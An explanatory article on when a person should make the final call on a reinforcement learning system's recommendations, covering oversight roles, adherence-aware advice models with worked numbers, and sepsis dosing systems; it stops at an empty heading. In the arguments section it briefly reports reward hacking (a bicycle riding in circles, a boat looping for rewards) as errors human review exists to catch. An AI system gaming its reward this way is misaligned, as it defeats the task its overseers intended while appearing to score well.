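# When a Person Should Make the Final Call on a Reinforcement Learning System's Recommendation

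## What it means for a person to make the final call

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to play board games, run cooling equipment and propose drug doses for hospital patients. Some of these systems have direct control, meaning that their actions take effect without anyone approving each one. Others recommend an action, and a person decides what happens. The final call is the person's power to make that decision after seeing the recommendation. An override is a decision to do something other than what the system recommended.

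Whether leaving the final decision to a person is the safe choice depends a good deal on what the system learned to do and on what the person can see.

### Learning by reward

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the task as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise reward. The system is not told which action is correct, so it has to discover which actions bring reward, and some bring it only much later. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, instead uses training examples labelled with the right answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

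One of the textbook's examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge at its dock. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Recharging earns nothing.

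Sutton and Barto leave most of the other quantities as symbols, so this example uses invented numbers. A successful search brings in 3 cans and a wait brings in 1. A search on a low battery has an even chance of ending in a rescue, which brings in no cans but leaves the battery full. A full battery lasts for the rest of the shift. The battery is now low, and three periods remain.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The action value of an action, also called its Q-value, is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Under this policy the robot's options compare as follows:

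| Action now | Expected reward this period | Action value (all three periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 4 |
| Search | 0 | 4.5 |
| Recharge | 0 | 6 |

A robot that waits gets one can, then recharges, then searches for the one remaining period, which makes 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 cans. A robot that recharges at once gets nothing now and 3 cans in each of the next two periods, which makes 6. So the action that looks best this period is the worst one over the shift. A person counting cans beside the robot might well call it back from the dock, and that override would reduce the total by two cans.

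Many real tasks have no fixed end. For these, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the system maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

Textbooks call a task laid out in this way a Markov decision process if the state records everything about the past that matters for the future. The state seldom does this in offices and hospitals. The robot's state includes only its battery level, so no policy based on that state can respond to a party upstairs that is about to produce forty empty cans. The action values also assume that the policy will keep choosing the actions, so they are wrong if a person follows its advice only some of the time.

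### The parts people play

People shape a reinforcement learning system long before it recommends anything. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) describes their role at every stage of the system's life. They choose the states, the actions and the reward. During training, they can demonstrate the task (a pilot might fly a plane for the system to copy), mark behaviour as good or bad, or say which of two attempts they prefer. They decide when the system is ready for use, then supervise and maintain it.

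Used broadly, "human in the loop" describes nearly every system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training material. People who use the phrase may therefore have quite different jobs in mind for the human.

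Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the cases more clearly by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops and waits, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system's action goes ahead anyway, the person is at most on the loop and works as a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. These are neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. The difference matters when the person is busy or asleep, because a level 6 system will then act without their review.

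Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early statement of the case against autonomous weapons, divides weapons into three types by how much humans are involved. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. The report classed a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

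Sorted by when the person acts, the main roles look like this:

| Role | When the person acts | Can the person stop this particular action? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying training feedback | Before the system goes into use | No |
| Setting limits in advance | Before the action arises | Only by having ruled it out beforehand |
| Making the final call | After the recommendation, before anything happens | Yes, and nothing happens without the person |
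| Watching and interrupting | While the system acts | Yes, if the person is quick enough |
| Reviewing afterwards | Once the action has taken effect | No, only later ones |

One person can hold several of these roles with the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which is a gate. It reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, which is a switch. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, although somebody may have adjusted the braking sensitivity earlier. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the decision, and it makes little sense to ask about the car as a whole.

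These arrangements also change over time. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

### When oversight counts as effective

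A person can hold an oversight role without doing any good in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Under it, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

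The group describes three ways for a person to make the final call, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone.

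Another name for that last condition is complementarity, and it is easy to underrate. The pair has to beat the system working alone as well as the person working alone. A doctor who makes better decisions with a system's advice, but would have done better still by simply following it, has not reached it. (Baum and Laux use "complementary" in a weaker sense, for a person and a system that work side by side and form separate judgements.)

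A person can make every final call without overseeing the system at all. Baum and Laux describe someone who must click "approve" on each decision and does so without thinking. That person is in the loop by any definition, but a well-prepared monitor outside the loop may protect people better. This is relevant to the legal duties of oversight in Europe.

### Arguments for and against

Four arguments favour giving a person the final call.

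- The person has information that never reaches the system. A judge who receives a computed risk score, to use an example from Baum and Laux, also has knowledge of the particular case and impressions of her own.
- The person can catch errors, including the awkward kind in which the system does exactly what its reward encouraged. Taylor mentions a bicycle that ended up riding in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards and never completed its task.
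- Someone must be answerable. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself as candidates for blame when a fully autonomous weapon acts unlawfully, and found none of them satisfactory.
- People ought to make some decisions themselves, however well a machine might make them. Killing is the usual example, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the worry from war to policing, where it also expects to see weapons that pick targets from sensor data.

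Four arguments go the other way.

- People reject good advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, and each override of a correct recommendation throws away part of what the system learned.
- Approval becomes a habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue" in people who have to approve one prompt after another.
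- Review costs time. In-the-loop control is the strongest form and also the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume grows.
- A nominal reviewer gives false assurance and then takes the blame. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers who offer a human in the loop as reassurance when hardly anyone has examined what the oversight involves. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", which can turn overseers into scapegoats.

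The arguments about information, errors, bad overrides and habit are claims about results, which experiments or field records can settle case by case. The claim that people ought to make certain decisions is a moral one, and better outcomes under direct control would not refute it by themselves. Answerability is also a moral demand, but it has force only if the person could have changed what happened, which is a question of fact.

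The complaint that people reject good advice does not cancel out the complaint that they approve recommendations out of habit, because the same person can approve a bad recommendation in the morning and overrule a good one in the afternoon. How often people override a system is therefore weak evidence of whether they should have the power to. It matters much more whether they override the recommendations that were wrong.

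### Why a sequence is harder to judge than a prediction

It is hard to tell which recommendations are wrong even when the system makes a one-off prediction, such as a risk score or a reading of a scan. With these predictions, the reviewer can at least examine a single output and form a separate opinion of the same case. Often the true answer becomes known later, and the reviewer learns from it.

A reinforcement learning system recommends one step in a longer course of action. The effects of that step may appear much later, mixed with the effects of other actions taken in between. If an operator overrides a recommendation at noon and things have gone badly by evening, the override may have been the mistake, or it may have been sound and a decision at three o'clock undid it. The override also changed the state from which the system made its next recommendation, and nobody can observe what would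 have happened if the operator had accepted the original one.

A good sequence can also open with a step that looks plainly wrong. The best-known case is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, by four games to one. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has a single reward, a win or a loss at the very end, so a player gets no signal along the way that a move was good. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game startled the commentators, who almost unanimously said that no human would play it. The engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. If one of those commentators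 had made the final call, AlphaGo would probably not have played the move.

Move 37's success does not justify letting every strange move through. People remember it because it worked, and AlphaGo did lose one of the five games. The bicycle that rode in circles must have looked odd too, and its oddness was a symptom of the failure that a human reviewer is supposed to stop. In both cases, the reviewer sees an action that no experienced person would take. A person who monitors such a system needs some signal that separates a bad action from one that is only unusual, a requirement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes for systems that act over many steps.

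The system's action values cannot supply that signal alone. They are estimates of future reward, so if the designers chose the wrong reward, riding in circles will have a high action value too. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the case that the state leaves out, records of how similar decisions turned out, or a chance to try the step where a mistake would do little harm.

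## A doctor who follows the advice only sometimes: a worked decision problem

A plan that would improve on current practice if a doctor followed all of it can do worse than current practice if she follows only part of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show this in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* with a decision problem small enough to solve by hand.

Their model has three ingredients. The baseline policy is what the doctor would do without the system. The recommended policy is what the system advises in each state. The adherence level, written θ, is the share of recommendations that she follows, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). What patients receive is a mixture:

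policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

At every step, the doctor takes the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually does. The model leaves out her reasons. It also assumes that each decision to take the advice is independent of the earlier ones, so a doctor who accepted the advice on Monday is no more likely to accept it on Tuesday.

### Two sound plans that mix badly

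The example has five states, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet number. They suggest that one could be a newly introduced treatment that the doctor is not used to prescribing. The other medical labels here are illustrative.

A patient arrives, and the doctor chooses between the new treatment and the usual one. She then chooses a follow-up, which leads to either recovery or failure. Recovery gives a reward of 1 in every period from then on, and failure gives 0. The new treatment also has its own reward of 0.1.

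Without the system, the doctor gives the usual treatment and follows it up correctly. She would follow up the new treatment incorrectly, but this has done no harm because she never prescribes it. The system recommends the new treatment and the correct follow-up. It would recommend the wrong follow-up for a patient on the usual treatment, but this does no harm if the doctor always follows its advice, because no patient would then be on the usual treatment.

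The discount factor is 0.5, so each period counts half as much as the one before. Recovery starts two periods after arrival and is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.50. The new treatment's own benefit comes after one period and adds 0.05. The unaided doctor therefore earns 0.50 per patient, and a fully compliant doctor earns 0.55.

A doctor who complies some of the time can go four ways:

| First choice | Follow-up | Probability | Result | Reward |
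|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (new treatment) | Advice | θ² | Recovery | 0.55 |
| Advice (new treatment) | Habit | θ(1 − θ) | Failure | 0.05 |
| Habit (usual treatment) | Advice | (1 − θ)θ | Failure | 0 |
| Habit (usual treatment) | Habit | (1 − θ)² | Recovery | 0.50 |

If she follows the advice half the time, each row has a probability of one quarter and the average is 0.275, little more than half of what she earned before she had the system.

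If the doctor follows a fraction θ of the advice, her average is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). The second term is negative until θ passes 0.95, so the advice beats no advice only if she follows more than 95% of it. At 90%, she averages 0.455. Following more of the advice can also lower her average, which drops from 0.415 to 0.28 when she goes from following 10% of it to 40%.

Both bad rows result from the doctor switching plans midway. In one, she accepts the unfamiliar first step and then departs from the plan, which leaves her with a patient she doesn't know how to treat. In the other, she declines the first step and then takes advice that was never meant to be used.

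The second fault is easy to repair. A method that finds the best action in every state, including states that a compliant doctor would never reach, would also recommend the right follow-up to the usual treatment. The average then becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9). Half compliance gives an average of 0.40, and the break-even point falls to 90%. Both thresholds appear in the paper, for different versions of the advice. The repair doesn't fix the first fault, which comes from the doctor's habits.

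With a single decision, following the advice some of the time can't be worse than both always and never following it, because the result is an average of the two. The same is true if the doctor decides once, at the start, whether to adopt the whole plan. She would then earn 0.5 + 0.05θ, or 0.525 if she adopted it for half her patients. So in this example it is safer to make the final call on the whole plan than on each step. But she then couldn't change course if a patient reacted badly to the first dose, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons for having a doctor there.

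### When the mixture beats both plans

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet then change only the reward for the state labelled failure, setting it to 2 per period, which makes that state a better recovery than the ordinary one. The follow-ups that were wrong before are now the best available.

The average becomes 0.55 + (1 − θ)(θ − 0.05). A doctor who follows half the advice averages 0.775, compared with 0.50 on her own and 0.55 if she always complies. She beats both figures whenever she follows more than 5% but less than 100% of the advice. This is complementarity, and it arises because the best plan combines the system's first step, the new treatment, with the doctor's follow-up.

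The mixture can beat both policies only if neither is optimal, but that condition is not sufficient. Suppose the doctor picks the worst of three drugs, the system recommends the second-best, and there is nothing else to decide. Neither choice is optimal, but a mixture only averages their results, so it cannot beat always following the system.

This version does not strongly support partial compliance. The best plan, the new treatment with the doctor's follow-up, earns 1.05. A doctor who follows the advice half the time carries out that plan for a quarter of her patients, by chance. A system that learned her follow-up could recommend the plan every time.

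### How much there is to lose

In the harmful version, the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level between 0 and 1 and any amount of reward, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can construct a problem in which advice designed for full compliance loses at least that much compared with no advice. Their proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, which gives more weight to the long-term effects of recovery and failure.

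With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the unaided doctor earns 98.01. Full compliance raises this by a tenth of a per cent, to 98.11, while 90% compliance lowers it by 18%, to 80.46. The break-even compliance rate is now about 99.95%.

The loss in total reward has no upper limit because the total grows as future rewards count for more. As a share of the unaided doctor's total reward, the loss in this example never exceeds one half. The example is also a worst case built for a proof, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

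Their simulations give a better idea of ordinary sizes. In one, a patient moves between five levels of severity and may die. The doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose, with lower doses earning more reward because they are less invasive. Under full compliance the best policy is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. The cost of ignoring partial compliance depends heavily on what the doctor does when she isn't complying:

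| Doctor's habit | Largest loss, compared with advice adjusted for her adherence | Adherence above which unadjusted advice is still best |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Always a high dose | About 0% | 20% |

The habit of giving high doses is nearly harmless here, presumably because it protects the sickest patients and is wrong only for the mildest cases. In another simulation, about machine maintenance, an operator who habitually never repaired anything lost up to 13.34%. The adherence level alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A hospital would also need to know what its doctors do in the situations that the recommendations lead to, and it has few records of those situations if the recommended treatment is new.

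### Advice for the doctor who will receive it

The remedy is to account for partial compliance when choosing recommendations. For each recommendation, the designer calculates the consequences if the doctor follows it with probability θ and otherwise acts from habit. These combined consequences define a new decision problem, which standard methods can solve as if the doctor always complied.

In the original five-state example, the future is worth 1 once a patient is on the usual treatment and 0.1 + θ once a patient is on the new one, because the doctor will choose the right follow-up only when she takes the advice. The system should therefore recommend the new treatment if θ is above 0.9 and the usual treatment if it is below. At 80% adherence (θ = 0.8), it should recommend the usual treatment.

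Advice chosen in this way never does worse than the baseline, because the system can always recommend the baseline. Its results also never get worse as adherence rises, whereas the results of unadjusted advice can. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the designer knows only that adherence lies in some range, planning for the lowest value in that range gives the best worst-case result. All these guarantees assume that the designer has an accurate model of the problem and of the doctor's habits.

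They cite one encouraging field result. Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommended box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses for orders where the packers were likely to overrule the system, and packing time fell by 4.5%. But choosing a box is a single decision, so the result is weak evidence about plans with several steps.

This remedy can mislead the doctor. If she sees "usual treatment" on the screen, she will probably assume it is the best option for the patient. In fact, the system's calculations favour the new treatment if it is followed through, and the screen shows the usual one only because she might not do that. If she knew this, she might ask for training in the follow-up or commit to the whole plan. A hospital that adjusts advice for adherence should tell its doctors, and ideally show them both plans.

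### Learning how often people comply

So far, θ has been a known number. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) have the system estimate θ as it runs, using the share of its recommendations followed to date. If the doctor has followed 7 out of 10 and follows the next one, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 8/11, or about 0.73.

The rest is a change to Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of every action value and corrects it after each step. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as if somebody were certain to take it. The adherence-aware version moves it towards

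reward + γ × [θ × value of the best next action + (1 − θ) × value of the habitual next action]

where γ is the discount factor. For the doctor in the five-state example, with θ at 0.7, the new treatment would come out at 0.8 against 1 for the usual one, and the system would stop recommending it.

Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the right values if θ is fixed and the person's habits are known and consistent. They tested the method in simulations of the machine-repair problem and of a shopkeeper ordering stock, with no real shopkeepers involved. It did slightly better than the baseline when adherence was below 50%, and clearly beat both the baseline and ordinary Q-learning when adherence was above 50%.

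Acceptances are hard to count because when the advice matches the doctor's habit, nobody can tell whether she followed the system or ignored it. If the system counted every agreement as compliance, it would estimate an adherence level of 60% for a doctor who never looked at the screen but happened to agree with it 60% of the time. But if it leaves agreements out, then once it estimates that θ is low, it will recommend what she does anyway and collect no further evidence that she has become more willing to follow advice.

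*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a way around this problem. Its algorithm starts with estimates that people will follow all advice and lowers them as refusals accumulate, so it keeps giving a piece of advice until there is evidence that people reject it. This is a sensible way to learn in a game, but in a hospital the early patients would be treated by doctors who only partly follow advice designed for full compliance, the same combination that caused the harm in the five-state example.

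Adherence is also more realistic in their model because it can vary with the state and the recommendation. A driver might accept "slow down" far more often than "overtake now".

### Speaking up only when it matters

Chen and colleagues let the system give no advice and leave the person to act alone, an option the earlier models lack. To make the system use this option, they penalize it by a small amount, β, for each piece of advice. They prove that it then advises only when advising now, and continuing well afterwards, is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone until the end. A designer can limit the amount of advice instead, for example to three pieces per game.

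They tested this on a version of Flappy Bird in which the player steers a bird across a grid of 7 by 20 cells, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third has both. Of the two simulated players, "Greedy" went for the nearest stars and "Safe" avoided the nearest walls. Both followed advice 90% of the time, except for the risky move of two cells up, which they accepted 70% of the time.

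With the penalty set at 0.3 of a star, the system mostly left Greedy alone among the stars and advised it among the walls. It did roughly the reverse for Safe. In both cases, it had learned to give advice where the player's own rule worked badly.

Under this rule, advice that a person is unlikely to follow has little expected value, so the system will tend to withhold it from a stubborn person even when that person is making a serious mistake. That may be right for a game, where constant prompting is a nuisance, but for a dangerous drug dose a designer would probably want the warning anyway, if only so that somebody else on the ward could see it. The simulated players never got annoyed or stopped paying attention, so the experiment cannot show whether rarer advice makes people listen more.

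### When the doctor has information that the system lacks

All these models assume that the person and the system see the same state, but the usual argument for giving a person the final call is that they see different states. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) work out what difference this makes, even for a system that has finished learning and knows exactly how treatments affect patients.

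In their example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a drug. She can see the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and financial circumstances. For privacy reasons the system sees only the corticosteroid level. For patients with a low level, these are the chances of a good health score:

| Mood and circumstances (hidden from the system) | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
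|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, wealthy | 20% | 90% | No drug |
| Positive, poor | 90% | 20% | Drug |
| Negative, wealthy | 80% | 30% | Drug |
| Negative, poor | 30% | 80% | No drug |
| Average (all four equally likely) | 55% | 55% | |

Based on the information available to the system, both options have a 55% chance of a good outcome, and no amount of further data about corticosteroid levels will distinguish them. The physician's patients do well in only 25% of cases, worse than if she flipped a coin, because she responds to the hidden facts but draws the wrong conclusion every time.

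Her choice is still very useful, because a system that is told what she intends to do, and then does the opposite, gets a good score in 85% of cases. Over the long run, the total reward was 4,649 for the physician alone, 12,147 for random treatment, 12,162 for the system alone, and 19,650 for the system when it was first told the physician's choice.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove two general results. A system that makes optimal use of the person's intended action can never do worse than one that ignores it. If the person's decision depends only on things the system also observes, the intended action adds nothing. The intended action can therefore help only if something hidden from the system influences the person's choice and also bears on the outcome, and the person's success rate alone is not enough to determine whether this is the case.

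Asking takes up the physician's time, so they also limited how often the system could do it. When it could ask at most 10% of the time, the reward rose only from 12,162 to 13,023. At 50% it reached 15,580, and at 90% it reached 18,736. The gain was roughly proportional to how often the system could ask, because the physician's hidden information is about equally valuable at every visit. In Flappy Bird, by contrast, a few critical stretches mattered most.

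*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that human intuition should stay "in the loop" for as long as it carries information about the task. In this example, the physician supplies that information and the system decides, usually against her. This is different from giving her the final call, which would put her patients back at 25%. The arrangement works only while she keeps forming her intentions as she did before and reports them honestly, and a physician who noticed that the system always did the opposite might well change her answers. Where privacy rules allow it, recording the patient's mood and circumstances would be simpler.

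### Overrides that have reasons

A fixed θ treats every override as a random event with the same probability. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet defend this by arguing that the system has no access to the doctor's reasons, so overrides look random to it. They also show that the method still works if adherence differs between states, as it might if doctors trusted the system less with critically ill patients. Neither point addresses a doctor who overrides because of something the state doesn't include.

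Take an invented case with 100 patients, ten of whom have an allergy that isn't in their records. A new treatment is worth 1 to most patients and −2 to those with the allergy. The usual treatment is worth 0.5 to everyone. The system recommends the new treatment for all 100, which would earn an average of 0.70. Three doctors each follow the advice for 90 patients:

| Which ten patients the doctor overrides for | Average reward |
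|---|---|
| The ten with the allergy | 0.95 |
| Ten at random | 0.68 |
| Ten without the allergy | 0.65 |

All three doctors have an adherence level of 90%. The first does much better than the system or her usual practice, and the other two do worse than the system alone. A model with a fixed θ predicts 0.68 for all of them. It would also recommend pushing the first doctor towards full compliance, which would lose a quarter of a point per patient.

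A second danger appears when the system learns from the first doctor's records. Every patient she gave the new treatment did well, because she had kept it from the ten with the allergy. The records therefore suggest that the treatment is worth 1.00 to everybody. If the hospital then let the system act alone, the average would fall to 0.70. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that when hidden facts influence both the decision and the result, standard learning methods give biased estimates, and the policy that looks best under those estimates may do worse than the person it replaces. Its remedy, like Zhang and Bareinboim's, is to give the system the person's action as an extra input. The system can learn how to use that input only from patients' results, which would teach it to give way when the first doctor intends to override and to do the opposite of what the physician in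 the corticosteroid example intends.

Which of the three doctors do real people resemble? *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that when people combine their own prediction with an algorithm's, they tend to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable information that it lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, summarises related work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. If this is typical, a fixed θ may describe many people fairly well, because they don't save their overrides for cases where they know something the algorithm doesn't. The match is loose, since averaging two predictions is different from choosing between two treatments. Field records of overrides in courts, child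 welfare and retail give more direct evidence.

Newer models drop the single number θ. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) draws the person's action from a probability distribution that depends on both the recommendation and the situation. A driver told to accelerate hard can then accelerate gently, whereas a fixed θ allows only the full recommendation or the old habit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and may combine it badly with the system's advice. One such error is correlation neglect, in which the person counts the advice as fresh evidence even though it rests partly on facts they have already weighed.

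Adherence can also change in response to the advice itself. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) accounts for patients' engagement when choosing what to recommend to them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that fully modeling such feedback would be intractable for problems with many steps, and even in simple ones trust may not settle at the right level. They cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision maker learns how good the machine's advice was only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. If she overrules a recommendation to order one, she never finds out whether it was right, so even a perfectly rational doctor can keep overruling a better machine indefinitely.

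## Sepsis treatment: doctors judging doses proposed by reinforcement learning

Intensive care doctors who treat sepsis face a problem much like the five-state example, with more doses to choose from and worse information. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip to refill the circulation and vasopressors to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up and can cause organ failure, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, and a dose that suits her now may not suit her in four hours.

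### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn these doses is the AI Clinician, which a group at Imperial College London published in 2018. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe it as a proof of concept. It divides a patient's stay into four-hour windows. In each window, it uses 48 features from the electronic record, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, to recommend a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Each dose is a broad range, and there are 25 possible combinations. The highest ranges are more than 240 ml of fluid an hour and more than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute.

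Festor, Jia and colleagues explain in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) that the system's only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The system has no target for blood pressure. Unlike the can-collecting robot, the AI Clinician couldn't learn by trying things, because that would have meant experimenting on patients, so its designers trained it on records of the doses that doctors had given and what happened next.

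Electronic records don't capture all the fluid that patients lose, so Habli and colleagues warn that the system could recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor may also ignore a blood result so odd that somebody probably mishandled the sample. Because the system uses only the patient's current state, it may recommend a sudden change in a vasopressor dose when doctors would usually change it gradually. In its favour, it makes a new recommendation for every patient every four hours, while busy doctors tend to leave a treatment alone after the patient's condition has changed, though that isn't always a mistake.

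### Why old records leave doubt

The designers judged the AI Clinician by off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a policy would do from records of decisions made under a different one. A common method is importance sampling. It gives each past patient a weight:

weight = product, over all steps, of (chance that the new policy gives the dose the patient received ÷ chance that doctors give it)

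The estimate is the weighted average of those patients' outcomes. Suppose doctors give a high dose to 20% of patients in a given clinical state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who received the high dose then counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and the others don't count at all. This is tolerable for a single decision because 200 of every 1,000 patients still count toward the estimate.

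The number of patients who receive every recommended dose falls quickly over a course of treatment. Three days contain 18 four-hour windows. If doctors happen to choose the recommended doses 80% of the time, about 18 patients in 1,000 would receive them in all 18 windows (0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%). If doctors choose them half the time, about four patients in a million would.

The remaining patients are unlikely to be typical. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of a later sepsis study, points out that doctors probably differ most over difficult cases, so the method over-represents clear-cut ones. Hidden facts also distort the estimate, as in the case of the doctor who knew about the allergy.

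When Festor, Jia and colleagues re-evaluated the AI Clinician, they estimated the value of its policy at 99.5 and the value of the doctors' policy at 0. The original design scored survival as 100 and death as −100. If the re-evaluation used the same scale, and ignoring discounting, 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 dies and 0 would mean that half of them do. In reality, about 20% of patients die within 90 days, which would give the doctors a score of about 60. The gap between the two policies is therefore probably due in large part to the estimation method, and it is weak evidence that the system's doses would save lives.

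### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a study known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) addressed the narrower question of when to start one drug, vasopressin. Patients in septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor noradrenaline first. Doctors can then add vasopressin, but guidelines don't set the noradrenaline dose at which they should do so. Each hour, the OVISS system recommends only whether to start vasopressin.

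The team trained the system on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. According to The Bottom Line, its reward includes 1 point for each hour survived, 3 points for an improvement in an organ-failure score, 1 point each for better blood pressure, lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of poor circulation) and less noradrenaline, and a 20-point penalty for death. Oddly, on the survival and death points alone, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24, the same as a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours.

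The team then compared the learned rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |

When a patient's treatment agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

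Some of the team's own checks weaken the result. The difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and the interval included 1 (no effect). Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole finding if it raised the odds of both death and the relevant treatment by about 46%, which is plausible in intensive care. Their data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it.

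A small hospital study shows that better outcomes among patients treated according to a rule are weak evidence for the rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to add vasopressin once noradrenaline reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. When doctors followed the protocol, 31% of patients died in hospital, compared with 53% when they didn't, and a difference remained after adjusting for severity of illness. The OVISS rule would often have broken this protocol, because half of its vasopressin starts came at a noradrenaline dose of 0.20 or below. Yet patients did better when their treatment agreed with either rule. Each rule may suit its own patients, but it seems at least as likely that agreement is partly a sign of a straightforward case or a well-run ward.

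The same doubt applies to newer systems. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) examines a reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one group and 3.1 more in another, but no doctor had used the system to treat any of them.

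### What the trials have found

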